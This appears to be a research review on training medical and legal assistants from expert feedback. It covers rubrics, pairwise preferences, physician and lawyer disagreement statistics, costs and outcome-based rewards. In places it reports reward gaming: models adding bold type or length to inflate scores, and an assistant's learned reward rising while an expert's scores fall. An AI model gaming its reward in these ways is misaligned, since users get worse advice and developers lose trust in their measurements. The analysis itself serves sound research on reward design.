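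Adjusting for style barely changed the ranking of the models, which Wu and colleagues take as reassurance. The result is reassuring for a ranking, where style averages out over many answers from each model. It is less so for a reward model, which scores single answers, because a model in training can add bold type to every one. A developer could fit the style terms alongside the reward and leave them out when scoring, but MedArena is only used to test models, and nobody has trained on its choices in this way.

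Doctors' choices can also differ from what automatic tests measure. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) trained models on more than 8,000 treatment records from a hospital in China. They trained one model to imitate the records, then trained a second further with GRPO. For 100 cases, doctors compared the two models' plans with the one in the record, without knowing which was which. They picked the imitating model's plan as the best in 51.2% of cases, the GRPO model's in 26.2% and the original doctor's in 22.7%.

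The GRPO model matched the records slightly more often (77.1% against 76.7%, averaged over three decisions), and fewer of its answers contained invented content (15.0% against 18.6%). The doctors rated the imitating model's reasoning as clearer and its plans as more feasible. A gain of less than half a point in matching the records is hardly enough for doctors to notice, though Liu and colleagues call the result a paradox. The records are also a questionable standard, since the doctors liked the recorded plan least. The safer conclusion is that experts' choices can reward well-explained answers even when those answers contain more invented content.

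### Training medical models on preferences

According to *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026), expert choices are expensive, so many medical research teams build preference pairs by treating an existing reference answer as preferred and a model's answer as rejected. Reference answers tend to be short and structured, while model answers tend to be long and explanatory. In tests on models that read medical images, models trained with DPO on such pairs learned to copy the length of the references but did not become more medically accurate, even though the measured reward improved. The medical difference between two answers may be a single word, such as "left" instead of "right", while the difference in style runs through the whole answer. Building both answers from the model's own outputs reduces the problem because they then share the same style.

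Other substitutes have the same weakness. For a medical dialogue system, *PrivMedChat* (2026) uses a physician's real reply as the preferred answer and has a general model, acting as a non-expert, write the rejected one. This yields some 10,000 to 50,000 pairs without manual labeling. The reward model learns to tell a physician's reply from a vaguer imitation, not a correct reply from a plausible wrong one. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) uses rewritten, more soothing replies as the preferred answers and the doctors' originals as the rejected ones. Doctors' replies are therefore preferred in one dataset and rejected in the other, and no doctor judged the pairs in either.

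DPO can also worsen skills it isn't meant to improve. Liu and colleagues used it to train a third infertility model, which chose the recorded treatment strategy slightly more often than the imitating model did (75.0% against 73.8%). But its initial diagnoses at least partly matched the record in only 41.3% of cases, down from 87.5%. The researchers suspect that noisy or ambiguous pairs caused the drop.

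*MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated setting for testing psychiatric interviews, uses clinicians' choices to train the grading model instead of the assistant. When the rating for part of an interview is uncertain, the grader writes five candidate evaluations, each with a rating and a rationale. A clinician picks the one that best fits the interview. Every candidate with the same rating as the pick counts as preferred and the others as rejected, and DPO trains the grader on the resulting pairs. If two candidates share the chosen rating, a single pick can supply six pairs. The method discards part of the clinician's judgment, because a candidate with the chosen rating counts as preferred even if its rationale is poor.

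## Deciding what to do when experts disagree

Training on a rubric or a comparison treats one expert's judgment as correct, although a second expert might have reached the opposite judgment about the same answer. A developer who pays for two opinions finds out how often experts disagree, and then has to decide what the model should learn from the answers they disagree on.

The largest set of repeated verdicts comes from HealthBench, where OpenAI used physicians to check its grading model. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians. In each one, a physician decided whether an answer met one of 34 general criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 answer-criterion pairs.

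### Three readings of the same split rate

The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but luck would produce much of that agreement. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two graders who ignored the answers and said "met" 77% of the time would split on only 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the actual splits with those expected from chance:

kappa = 1 − 0.225 / 0.354 = 0.36

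Kappa can differ even when raw agreement is similar. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had two physicians grade an answer to each. The two agreed on 75.6% of verdicts, slightly less often than HealthBench's physicians, but their kappa was higher, at 0.51. These figures imply they would have agreed by chance on about half of their verdicts, compared with 65% in HealthBench.

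A kappa of 0.36 looks poor, but the same 22.5% can also look fairly good. Suppose every case has a right verdict and each physician misses it with probability *e*, independently of the other. They split when exactly one of them is wrong:

2 × *e* × (1 − *e*) = 0.225

This gives *e* = 0.13, so each physician would be right 87% of the time, and both would be wrong on fewer than 2% of cases. If errors are equally likely in both directions, about 86% of the answers really met their criterion. A "met" verdict would then be right about 98% of the time, but a "not met" verdict only about half the time, because physicians would wrongly fail some of the many answers that met their criterion. On these assumptions, a developer who can afford only some second opinions should get them for the "not met" verdicts.

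The split rate would also be 22.5% if physicians were unanimous on 55% of cases and evenly divided on the other 45%, because two graders split half the time when opinion is evenly divided. Many cases would then have no right verdict. HealthBench's data can't show which explanation is closer to the truth, since 94.1% of its cases had exactly two graders. A developer could find out by sending a sample of the split cases to two more physicians. The new pair should agree with each other on about 77% of the sample if the splits come from independent mistakes, and on about 50% if opinion is evenly divided.

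It would also help to have the same physician mark the same case twice, which nobody did for HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread atypical breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### What the splits depend on

Borgohain and Mariathas used a statistical model to divide the variation in physicians' verdicts among its sources. Differences in how strict the physicians are account for 2.4%, and differences in how easy the criteria are to meet account for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% is specific to the individual case, and they interpret it as noise in the physicians' judgment.

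That interpretation goes too far, because the model has no term for the answer itself. Even when two physicians agree that one answer asks about allergies and another doesn't, the difference between those answers is counted in the remainder. As a rough estimate, with two graders per case, the variance within cases is half the split rate, or 0.1125, and the total variance is 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.177. Disagreement therefore makes up about 64% of the variation, and the other 36% (the kappa again) consists of differences that both physicians see. Criteria account for 15.8 points of the 36, which leaves about 20 for real differences between answers. So about a quarter of the 81.8% remainder isn't disagreement.

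Disagreements between physicians are still hard to predict. The criterion explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Removing the seven physicians with the most unusual grading lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. A predictor that used features such as the answer's length and the criterion's wording scored 0.58, where guessing would score 0.5. A developer therefore can't easily identify the contested cases without paying for a second grader.

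Specialty made no clear difference either. Split rates varied a little across 26 specialties, but no two differed significantly. Among the larger specialties, rates ranged from 20.8% in family medicine to 24.1% in emergency medicine. Physicians grading within their own specialty split about as often as those grading outside it, but this is weak evidence because HealthBench doesn't record graders' specialties. A language model labeled the questions by specialty, and the researchers inferred each physician's field from the cases that physician graded. On average, only 42% of a physician's cases belonged to the inferred field. Cardiologists, for example, may well agree more about heart questions, and this test could have missed it.

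Missing information had a much clearer effect. Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty involved.

| Physicians' tag for the conversation | Cases | Share with a split |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Real medical uncertainty does not change the odds that physicians disagree about whether an answer passes, but missing context multiplies them by 2.55, from 0.15 to 1 when nothing is uncertain to 0.39 to 1. If someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe without giving an age or saying whether they have kidney trouble, one physician may pass an answer that suits most adults while another fails it for not asking. Similarly, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that most disagreements in general-purpose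 comparisons came from causes such as underspecified tasks and differences in response style.

For the medical uncertainty result, physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that an answer admitted the uncertainty, so the result doesn't show that physicians agree about uncertain medicine.

### Experts with different standards

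Some experts disagree because they want different things from an answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers from language models to invented messages about mental health. They first practiced using the eight five-point scales together for 90 minutes, but the reliability of a single rating was still between 0.09 and 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The ratings differed most for answers to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and least for answers about ADHD.

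The least reliable scale rated how clearly an answer stated the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. When a colleague gave an answer a 4, this psychiatrist gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both positions are reasonable, and more practice with the scale wouldn't remove the difference. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such differences are, and a scale will almost automatically look unreliable when one rater gives nearly every answer a 2.

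Jafari and colleagues object that averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, a standard that neither expert holds. Training on the average may also teach the model the strict rater's rule rather than a compromise, because adding the reminder raises the strict rater's score sharply and probably leaves the lenient rater's unchanged. The model would then add the reminder even in a crisis, although the third psychiatrist worried about answers so cold or generic that people close the chat.

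Constant differences in strictness between experts are less harmful. One psychiatrist's ratings averaged 0.55 points above the strictest colleague's, but under GRPO this gap cancels out if the same expert rates every answer to a question. If different experts rate different answers to the same question, an answer's reward depends partly on who rated it.

### How often lawyers agree

For legal answers, the closest figure comes from JudgmentBench. Yang and colleagues found that 66.2% of lawyers' choices matched the majority choice of the other lawyers who had judged the same two quality levels on the same task (95% interval 61.8% to 70.7%).

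This result doesn't show that lawyers agree less than HealthBench's physicians, whose agreement was 77.5%. Chance agreement is 50% when choosing between two answers but 65% on HealthBench's criteria. The study compared each lawyer with a majority, which tends to raise the figure because a majority is steadier than a single colleague. But the lawyers generally read different versions of the answers, which tends to lower it. There were only three cases in which more than one lawyer compared the same two answers.

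The 66.2% is also almost the same as the share of choices that favored the higher quality level (66.9%). The pooled choices favored the higher level in about nine out of ten groups, so matching one's colleagues mostly meant picking the higher level. We can therefore learn little from the 66.2% about how often two lawyers would choose the same answer from the same pair.

Nagl surveys other legal studies in which several people graded the same text. Attorneys who marked answers to legal research questions against yes-or-no criteria agreed with a kappa of 0.64. On a German mock exam, 15 or 16 people graded each script without a point scheme, and the highest and lowest grades differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. On another German mock exam, a grading scheme narrowed the spread between graders from 5.25 points to 2.94. Most of these graders were marking students' exams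 rather than advice to clients, but the results suggest that much legal disagreement comes from leaving the standard unstated.

### Adjudicating or taking a majority

In adjudication, experts review a disagreement and agree on one verdict. Hisada and colleagues had a group that included physicians do this for the Japanese conversations. The review also exposed faults in the rubrics that voting on whether an answer met the criteria would not have fixed. More than a third of the problems they corrected were already in HealthBench, including criteria that gave both +7 and −10 points for the same advice to stop a medication, and another that deducted 8 points for good first-aid instructions.

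A majority vote can't settle most of the disagreements in HealthBench, because it needs at least three graders and most of those cases had only two. If physicians err independently 13% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 4.6% of the time. A developer can get the same error rate by asking a third physician only when the first two disagree, which takes about 2.2 judgments per case instead of three.

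Both methods turn a contested verdict into a definite one, so training pushes the model as strongly towards it as towards a verdict nobody disputes. This is useful when the experts disagreed because one of them made a mistake. When they hold different standards, the model learns only the adjudicator's or the majority's. Nagl describes a Thai study of bar-exam answers in which the grading rules did not cover a point and three examiners disagreed on how to read it. Of 26 language models that graded the answers, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, although it was defensible.

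A developer could also give more weight to reliable experts, an option that *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) discusses. The HealthBench figures suggest that this wouldn't help much in medicine, since differences in strictness account for only 2.4% of the variation.

### Leaving contested verdicts out

Dropping contested verdicts removes noise from the reward. The developer would have to drop individual cases, because every criterion has some disagreement and dropping the most contested criteria would barely reduce it. But the contested cases are not a random sample. Physicians split on 30.0% of cases about asking for context and 25.8% of those about emergency referrals, compared with 19.2% of those about expressing uncertainty. Training would therefore lose the most information about when to ask a question and when to send someone to hospital, which are among the most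 important things for an advice assistant to learn.

Dropping a criterion that experts disagree on also gives the remaining criteria more weight. For example, two physicians might disagree about whether an answer told the parent of a feverish newborn urgently enough to see a doctor. If the developer drops that criterion, the answer is scored only on its advice about feeding and clothing.

The closest training evidence comes from ConRub-Med, which used criteria that three models agreed on. But that filter selects criteria by whether models propose them, and physicians can agree that a criterion belongs in a rubric yet disagree about whether an answer meets it.

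### Keeping the split in the reward

Instead of forcing a verdict, a developer can keep the share of experts on each side, which researchers call a soft label. An answer that one of two physicians passes gets half the criterion's points. For comparisons, suppose seven of ten lawyers prefer answer A. The reward model's penalty becomes

−0.7 × ln *P* − 0.3 × ln(1 − *P*)

where *P* is the predicted chance that a lawyer prefers A. The penalty is lowest at *P* = 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of 0.85 between the two scores. With the majority label, the penalty is −ln *P*, which keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the reward model toward certainty about a choice that three lawyers in ten rejected.

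The evidence for soft labels comes from other fields. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that the share of votes is a better estimate of how people judge an example than any single vote. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) trained two models to find arguments with unstated premises. Annotators had disagreed most on these implicit arguments. The model trained on vote shares found 70.6% of them, while the one trained on majority votes found 60.8%. The two models also had different training objectives, and the paper calls the results preliminary.

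Two votes give only a crude estimate of the share of experts who favor an answer, since a one-to-one split gives 50% even if the true share is 80%. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) found that when image labels came from only a few votes per image, training on the individual votes worked better than training on their average. With many votes per image, the two methods did equally well. A developer with two verdicts per case might therefore keep both as separate training examples, though nobody has tested this on medical or legal answers.

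Soft labels don't make the assistant reflect both sides. If 60% of physicians would approve one answer and 40% another, the first earns more reward, and training will favor it just as it would under a majority vote. A middling score also doesn't show whether every expert finds the answer adequate or half of them find it dangerous. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry formula fail to account for this kind of division. Developers could use the split to withhold reward from any answer that a sizable minority considers harmful, but they would need to record why experts objected.

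### Supplying the missing context

If physicians disagree because a question lacks a relevant detail, the developer can add it. For example, a question about ibuprofen can state that the person is 70 and has kidney disease, so that both physicians judge the answer against the same facts.

Borgohain and Mariathas describe the effect of missing context as modest because it explains only about 3% of the variation in splits, but the effect looks larger when measured by the number of splits. Of the tagged cases, 19.2% had a split. If the cases with missing context split only as often as those with no uncertainty, the rate would fall to about 13%, removing nearly a third of the splits. That is an upper limit, because the researchers compared different conversations and did not rewrite any, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between them, including the criteria that physicians applied.

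Training still needs some incomplete questions, so that the model learns to ask for missing facts. A developer could keep a complete and an incomplete version of a question. The criterion for the complete version would require the right advice, and the criterion for the incomplete version would state which fact the assistant has to ask about. Stating the fact may also reduce disagreement among physicians, because they no longer have to decide for themselves whether asking was necessary.

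### Errors that experts share

Developers often defend a grading model by showing that it agrees with experts as well as the experts agree with each other. In Hisada and colleagues' test, all nine versions of the grading models agreed with the adjudicated verdicts more closely (0.80 to 0.85, on a measure close to plain agreement here) than the two physicians agreed with each other (0.76).

But two imperfect judges disagree whenever either one makes a mistake, while a judge compared with settled verdicts disagrees mostly because of its own mistakes. Comparing the two agreement rates therefore favors the second judge. Physicians who agree with each other 75.6% of the time and err independently would each match a perfect set of verdicts 86% of the time, so the best grading model was roughly as accurate as one physician. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) gives the same warning about models that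 it compared with the average of two experts' ratings of emotional support. The warning also applies to the study of legal research answers. Grading models reached kappas of 0.71 to 0.73, against the attorneys' 0.64 with each other, but the study compared the models with the majority of three attorneys.

None of these figures can reveal an error that the experts share. If physicians trained on the same outdated guideline all approve the same wrong advice, they show no disagreement, and a grading model that also approves it is scored as fully agreeing with them. The earlier calculation of 13% error misses such cases because it assumes independent mistakes. A developer who picks the grading model that best matches physicians will tend to pick one that repeats their shared errors, and training will then reward the wrong advice every time.

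A criterion can be wrong even when everyone applies it correctly. Hisada and colleagues machine-translated a Brazilian conversation about chest pain into Japanese, along with its rubric, which awarded nine points for giving Brazil's emergency numbers. None of 54 answers earned those points, and any two physicians applying the rubric would have agreed on that. Of the same 54 answers, 48 earned the points after the physicians changed the numbers to Japan's 119.

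To find errors like these, a developer has to check the criteria against something besides another opinion. In the Japanese project, the language model that drafted the changes had to cite guidelines, government pages or package inserts, which the physicians could check. A lawyer can likewise check an eviction deadline against the statute.

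## Costing the signals and combining them

Most of the cost of an expert signal is paid time, including time for second opinions, adjudication and checks against a statute. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues timed lawyers at both kinds of judgment. They valued an hour at $125 for lawyers recruited by Snorkel AI and at $1,000 for lawyers at large firms, who took part through pro bono programs.

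| Task | Time | At $125 an hour | At $1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring one answer with an existing rubric | 4.73 min (median) | $9.85 | $78.83 |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 1.92 min (median) | $4.00 | $32.00 |
| Writing a rubric | 60 min (assumed) | $125 | $1,000 |

A budget based on these medians would be too small. The lawyers spent about 242 hours on some 3,000 judgments, over 40% more than the medians imply, because some judgments took far longer than the typical one. Comparisons may also take longer in other projects. Each lawyer compared three pairs made from the same three answers, so they had already read both answers in the last pair. Yang and colleagues add that lawyers may have saved time with shortcuts, such as favoring the longer answer.

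### When a rubric pays for itself

If a lawyer needs an hour to write a rubric, they could make about 31 comparisons in the same time. That isn't enough to rank a single group of 16 training answers, since sorting 16 items takes about 45 comparisons even without mistakes. At the next training step the model writes new answers, and the lawyer would have to start again. A grading model can apply the finished rubric to all the answers without any more of the lawyer's time.

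A reward model can close this gap because each comparison helps score answers to every question, while an hour spent on a rubric usually covers one question. Writing rubrics for 20,000 questions, the size of Gunjal and colleagues' medical set, would take 20,000 hours and cost $2.5 million at the lower rate. Comparing one pair of answers per question would take 640 hours and cost $80,000.

The saving holds only if experts' preferences on some questions also apply to others. A preference for answers that start with the next step probably carries over from evictions to unpaid wages, but a ten-day deadline doesn't. The model's answers also have to stay similar to the ones the experts compared, but they change as it learns. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes periodic fresh human feedback as the standard remedy, but calls it costly and slow. Each refresh of 5,000 comparisons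 would add 160 hours, or $20,000.

A rubric costs less per question when several questions can share it. If more than 31 tenants' questions depend on the same rules for a California summons, spending an hour writing one rubric for all of them costs less than comparing one pair of answers to each question.

Experts can also revise a drafted rubric instead of writing one from scratch. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, had GPT-5.1 draft rubrics for 7,034 medical questions and physicians revise them. They report 632.2 hours of work at $24 an hour, or $15,172.80, which comes to 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per question. Revising a rubric therefore takes about as long as three comparisons, while writing one from scratch takes as long as 31.

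The figure looks low, though. For each question, three physicians chose the better of two answers, a physician reviewed the draft, and an independent physician then audited the changes. A quarter of the rubrics needed more than one round of revision. If the total covers all this work, each step took about a minute or less.

### Grading calls and the cost of a wrong reward

Training on 20,000 questions with 16 answers each, in three passes, produces 960,000 answers to grade. Grading them would cost $960 with a small model at a tenth of a cent per answer, or $19,200 at 20 times that price, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both sums are small beside $2.5 million of lawyers' time, so a cheaper grader saves relatively little when experts write the rubrics. When a model writes them, grading may be one of the largest costs.

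Paying more for a grader doesn't always help. Lyu and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter grader matched GPT-4.1's verdicts 87.6% of the time, while one with 235 billion parameters matched them 87.9% of the time. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, compared graders with human verdicts on 1,000 questions, half general and half expert, and chose GPT-4.1-mini as a compromise between accuracy and price. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the graders averaged 0.811 on general questions and 0.768 on expert ones, so a developer should test graders in the field where they will be used.

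A wrong reward can cost more than the experts and the grader combined, as OpenAI found when it had to withdraw the GPT-4o update. Lyu and colleagues' data suggest how often lay choices are wrong by physicians' standards. Physicians re-judged pairs of answers that ordinary users had already compared, and matched the users' choices 60% to 64% of the time. But two physicians agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, since all three agreed on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest. A lay choice may therefore be only a little less reliable than a physician's, and far cheaper. The bigger problem is that lay errors can lean in one direction, such as toward reassurance.

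A mistake in a rubric has more effect than a mistake in one comparison. If a lawyer enters an outdated deadline in a rubric, it distorts the reward for all 48 answers generated for that question over three passes, while a wrong choice in one comparison adds one bad label among thousands. Developers should therefore spend most of their review time on the few criteria worth the most points.

### Turning comparisons into rubrics

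Rubrics omit what their writers don't foresee, and comparisons don't record why an expert preferred one answer. Several teams combine the two by having a model write criteria that distinguish one answer from another.

In ClinAlign, physicians first compared pairs of answers. GPT-5.1 then read each question, both answers and the majority choice, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria for the physicians to correct. The team later condensed the corrected rubrics into 119 general principles, sorted by urgency, uncertainty, the asker's expertise and the type of task. For a new question, a model finds the relevant principles and turns them into specific criteria. The table shows how a four-billion-parameter model scored after training on each kind of rubric.

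| Training rubrics in ClinAlign | HealthBench-Hard | All of HealthBench | Medical reasoning test | Medical safety and ethics test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts that physicians corrected | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Made from the 119 principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| The same, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

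The physicians' corrections raised the overall HealthBench score by 4.1 points but lowered the safety score by 3.6. Rubrics made from the principles did about as well on HealthBench without a physician editing each one, although the principles came from the physicians' earlier edits. Adding questions helped on every test. In a separate experiment with a fixed amount of computing, scores kept rising as the number of questions grew from 1,000 to 20,000. This suggests that a developer who has paid for a good set of general criteria should spend any further money on covering more kinds of question.

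However, the drafting prompt asked for criteria "in positive, additive form", which reward what an answer includes. HealthBench's criteria mostly do the same, so the gains may partly come from longer answers, as in the experiments on gaming.

Zhang and colleagues compare strong answers before training starts, because they argue that mistakes about the best answers do the most damage. In the standard theory, a model fully trained on a reward gives each answer a probability proportional to

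*P*(answer, original model) × exp(reward / β)

where β sets how firmly training holds the model to its original behavior. If β is 0.1, a reward of 0.1 multiplies an answer's weight by 2.7, a reward of 0.5 by 148 and a reward of 0.9 by about 8,100. Mixing up two poor answers therefore changes little, but mixing up an excellent answer and a merely good one changes a lot.

Their method scores a pool of strong models' answers with the current rubric, then has GPT-4.1 write criteria for what separates the top two. It then repeats the process. On health questions, a model trained on the initial rubrics beat a stronger model's answers 21.7% of the time. Four rounds of refinement with varied, strong answers raised this to 34.4%, and the HealthBench score rose from 0.300 to 0.351. One round with a weaker model's answers raised the win rate only to 22.4%. GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and judged the wins,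 so the HealthBench gain is the more independent evidence. If the argument also holds for human experts, a developer should show them pairs of strong answers, even though these take more care to judge.

Rezaei and colleagues' method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria during training. At each step, a model compares eight answers from the assistant with eight from an earlier version and turns any useful differences into weighted criteria. It adds these to the human-written rubric for that question, typically about eight at a time. If some answers to the tenant's question ask how the papers arrived and others don't, the model could add this missing criterion to the lawyer's rubric.

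If the existing criteria are correct, the error in the training update is provably at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. A model that adds an incorrect criterion, such as a wrong thirty-day deadline, makes the reward worse.

On science and mathematics questions, the trained model's win rate was 51.8% with human-written rubrics alone. Adding criteria raised it to between 56.5% and 61.0%, depending on which earlier version supplied the comparison answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the wins. On AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction following, the win rate rose from 46.4% to as much as 55.0%. After an adjustment for length, the same model improved only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so much of the raw gain may come from longer answers. The experiment included no medical or legal questions, and no expert made the comparisons.

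*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) works in the other direction, using pairs of synthetic answers to decide which of two rubrics is better. The paper states that the cost grows with every round because the method refines a separate rubric for each question, and that the comparing model may misjudge answers whose quality it can't verify. The second limit could matter for legal advice, for example when an answer gives an unfamiliar court deadline.

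Some of this evidence comes from companies that sell expert data. *Chasing the Tail*, the OnlineRubrics paper, *Rubrics as Rewards* and PRBench all have authors at Scale AI. Snorkel AI recruited 40 of the 51 lawyers for *JudgmentBench* and has an author on the paper. Scale AI benefits if developers believe that human-written rubrics beat model-written ones, as Rezaei and colleagues found on most of their measures. But Scale AI's researchers also published the finding that model-written rubrics can match those written by physicians, as well as Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence of gaming.

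### Written feedback, assisted comparisons and user complaints

Experts can also explain their judgments in writing. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, fine-tuned a reward model to reproduce an expert's full written assessment of an answer, including the score. They trained an assistant on that reward for a few hundred steps, had the expert assess a new batch of answers, updated the reward model and continued training.

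The baseline was training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 assessed answers. In short-story writing, written feedback achieved about 80% of the baseline's improvement with up to 20 times fewer assessments, and all of it with a third as many. In planning research experiments, it achieved all of the improvement with a tenth as many. A reward model trained only on the scores failed quickly. Within 200 steps of each update, the assistant's reward was rising while the expert's scores for its answers were falling.

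If a lawyer could write an assessment in the 4.73 minutes that a rubric score takes, 100,000 assessments would cost about $985,000 at the lower rate, and 10,000 would cost about $98,500. Written assessments would probably take longer. But the "expert" in both experiments was a stronger language model that wrote detailed reasoning about every answer, while a busy lawyer might write two lines. Neither task was medical or legal, and the researchers ran each method only once or twice.

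Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers could compare answers using a rubric as a guide, without adding up points. This is only a proposal. A rubric might remind a hurried lawyer to check the deadline, but it might also distract them from the qualities that comparison without a rubric is meant to catch. Comparing answers this way did not help GPT-5 on the law exams that Nagl describes, but it might help a lawyer.

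Developers could also use thumbs-down clicks to choose which answers experts review, though none of the training experiments described here did this. As a hypothetical example, suppose 2% of 100,000 answers contain a serious error, and users give a thumbs-down to 2% of the faulty answers and 1% of the sound ones. Experts who read all 1,020 marked answers would find 40 of the 2,000 faulty answers and miss the other 1,960. About one in 25 of the answers they read would be faulty, compared with one in 50 in a random sample.

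The method also fails if users give reassuring but wrong answers fewer thumbs-down clicks than correct ones, because the marked answers would then contain fewer errors than a random sample. Ye and Benton looked for informative cases by picking answers on which their reward model was inconsistent or disagreed with the expert. The resulting rewards were no better than with random selection, though the pool had only about 100 answers. A developer should therefore choose part of each review batch at random and include some answers with a thumbs-up.

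### Rewards tied to what happened to patients

An expert's verdict is a prediction about whether advice will help. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) instead uses whether the patient survived. A language model proposes treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and a separate model chooses among them. The second model learns from hospital records, with a reward of +100 for survival, −100 for death and zero for every earlier step. The outcome affects which treatment the system selects, while the language model learns to explain treatments from clinicians' recorded actions.

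Using survival as the reward avoids deciding in advance how much each vital sign matters, but the signal is rare and late. *medR* (2026) points out that a system penalized for a death 60 days after discharge may learn that stabilizing and discharging the patient was a mistake. It argues that a system should be judged only on outcomes it can control, and it tests an alternative that rewards step-by-step improvement in the patient's condition.

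Other papers use records of care without using outcomes directly. For colon cancer, *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) has a judge compare the model's plan with the oncologist's documented one and score whether the model gathered the right information and reasoned from it. The paper acknowledges that the oncologist's plan may not be the only defensible one. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) proposes to learn rewards from texts such as discharge summaries, which describe how patients responded to treatment, and says this approach is largely unexplored.

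The gap between experts' approval and patients' health is clearest in a trial of AI Consult, a tool in Kenya that reads clinicians' notes and warns of possible mistakes. In an earlier study of 39,849 visits, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without it and followed about 9,300 of their patients for 14 days.

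Experts again preferred the records of clinicians with the tool, with about 70% higher odds of a better rating for each of diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. Patients' satisfaction was the same in both groups. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for the clinician and clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so any effect on health was too small for the trial to detect. The trial tested a finished tool, so it doesn't show which training reward would have done better.

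A reward based on whether clinicians accepted an alert's advice would have penalized many good alerts. Experts rated 918 of 1,000 serious alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The experts judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases.

### Choosing a signal for each kind of assistant

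A developer can start by asking who can check the answer, whether an expert could list in advance what makes it right, and how many questions depend on the same facts.

**Health questions from the public** vary widely, and the people asking can't check the answers. The ClinAlign and Health-SCORE results support applying general, physician-reviewed criteria to as many real questions as possible. Emergencies should have their own rubrics, with the medical decision written into the criteria. The developer should ask users only whether they understood the answer and what they plan to do. Even a well-trained assistant may not be ready for triage. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage for now and calls performance in real triage the decisive test.

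Users of **clinician tools** are experts, so their choices between answers are more useful than lay users' choices. These choices also take little time, with a median of 55 seconds on MedArena. But clinicians can dismiss good advice, so the product should ask for a reason and specialists should recheck a sample. Documented treatment plans can supply reference answers for rubrics if reviewers also accept other defensible plans.

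The economic case for rubrics is strongest in consumer legal help. Many tenants' questions depend on the same deadline, form and court, all of which a lawyer can check against the statute. One rubric per procedure and state could serve hundreds of questions, and the lawyer should date it so that the developer knows when to update it. Some training questions should still omit the state. Comparisons are then mainly useful for judging which of two answers with the right deadline is clearer.

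The case for comparisons is strongest in law-firm drafting, where much of what makes a draft good is hard to list. The evidence from *JudgmentBench* applies most directly here, as does its warning about length, so the developer should pair drafts of similar length. A short rubric can still catch faults, such as invented citations, that a lawyer comparing drafts quickly may miss. At $1,000 an hour, 1,000 comparisons would cost $32,000, the same as 32 rubrics that take an hour each.

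### Checks before release

Tests before release should not reuse the training signal. In Health-SCORE, Yang and colleagues scored their models on physicians' original rubrics rather than on the 29 criteria used as the reward. They also recommend checking answers for repetitive or templated text, testing with adversarial cases and updating the rubrics and the grader periodically. Since their 29 criteria came from HealthBench, a stricter test would use new rubrics written by experts who haven't seen the training ones. The new rubrics should include criteria for what an answer must avoid.

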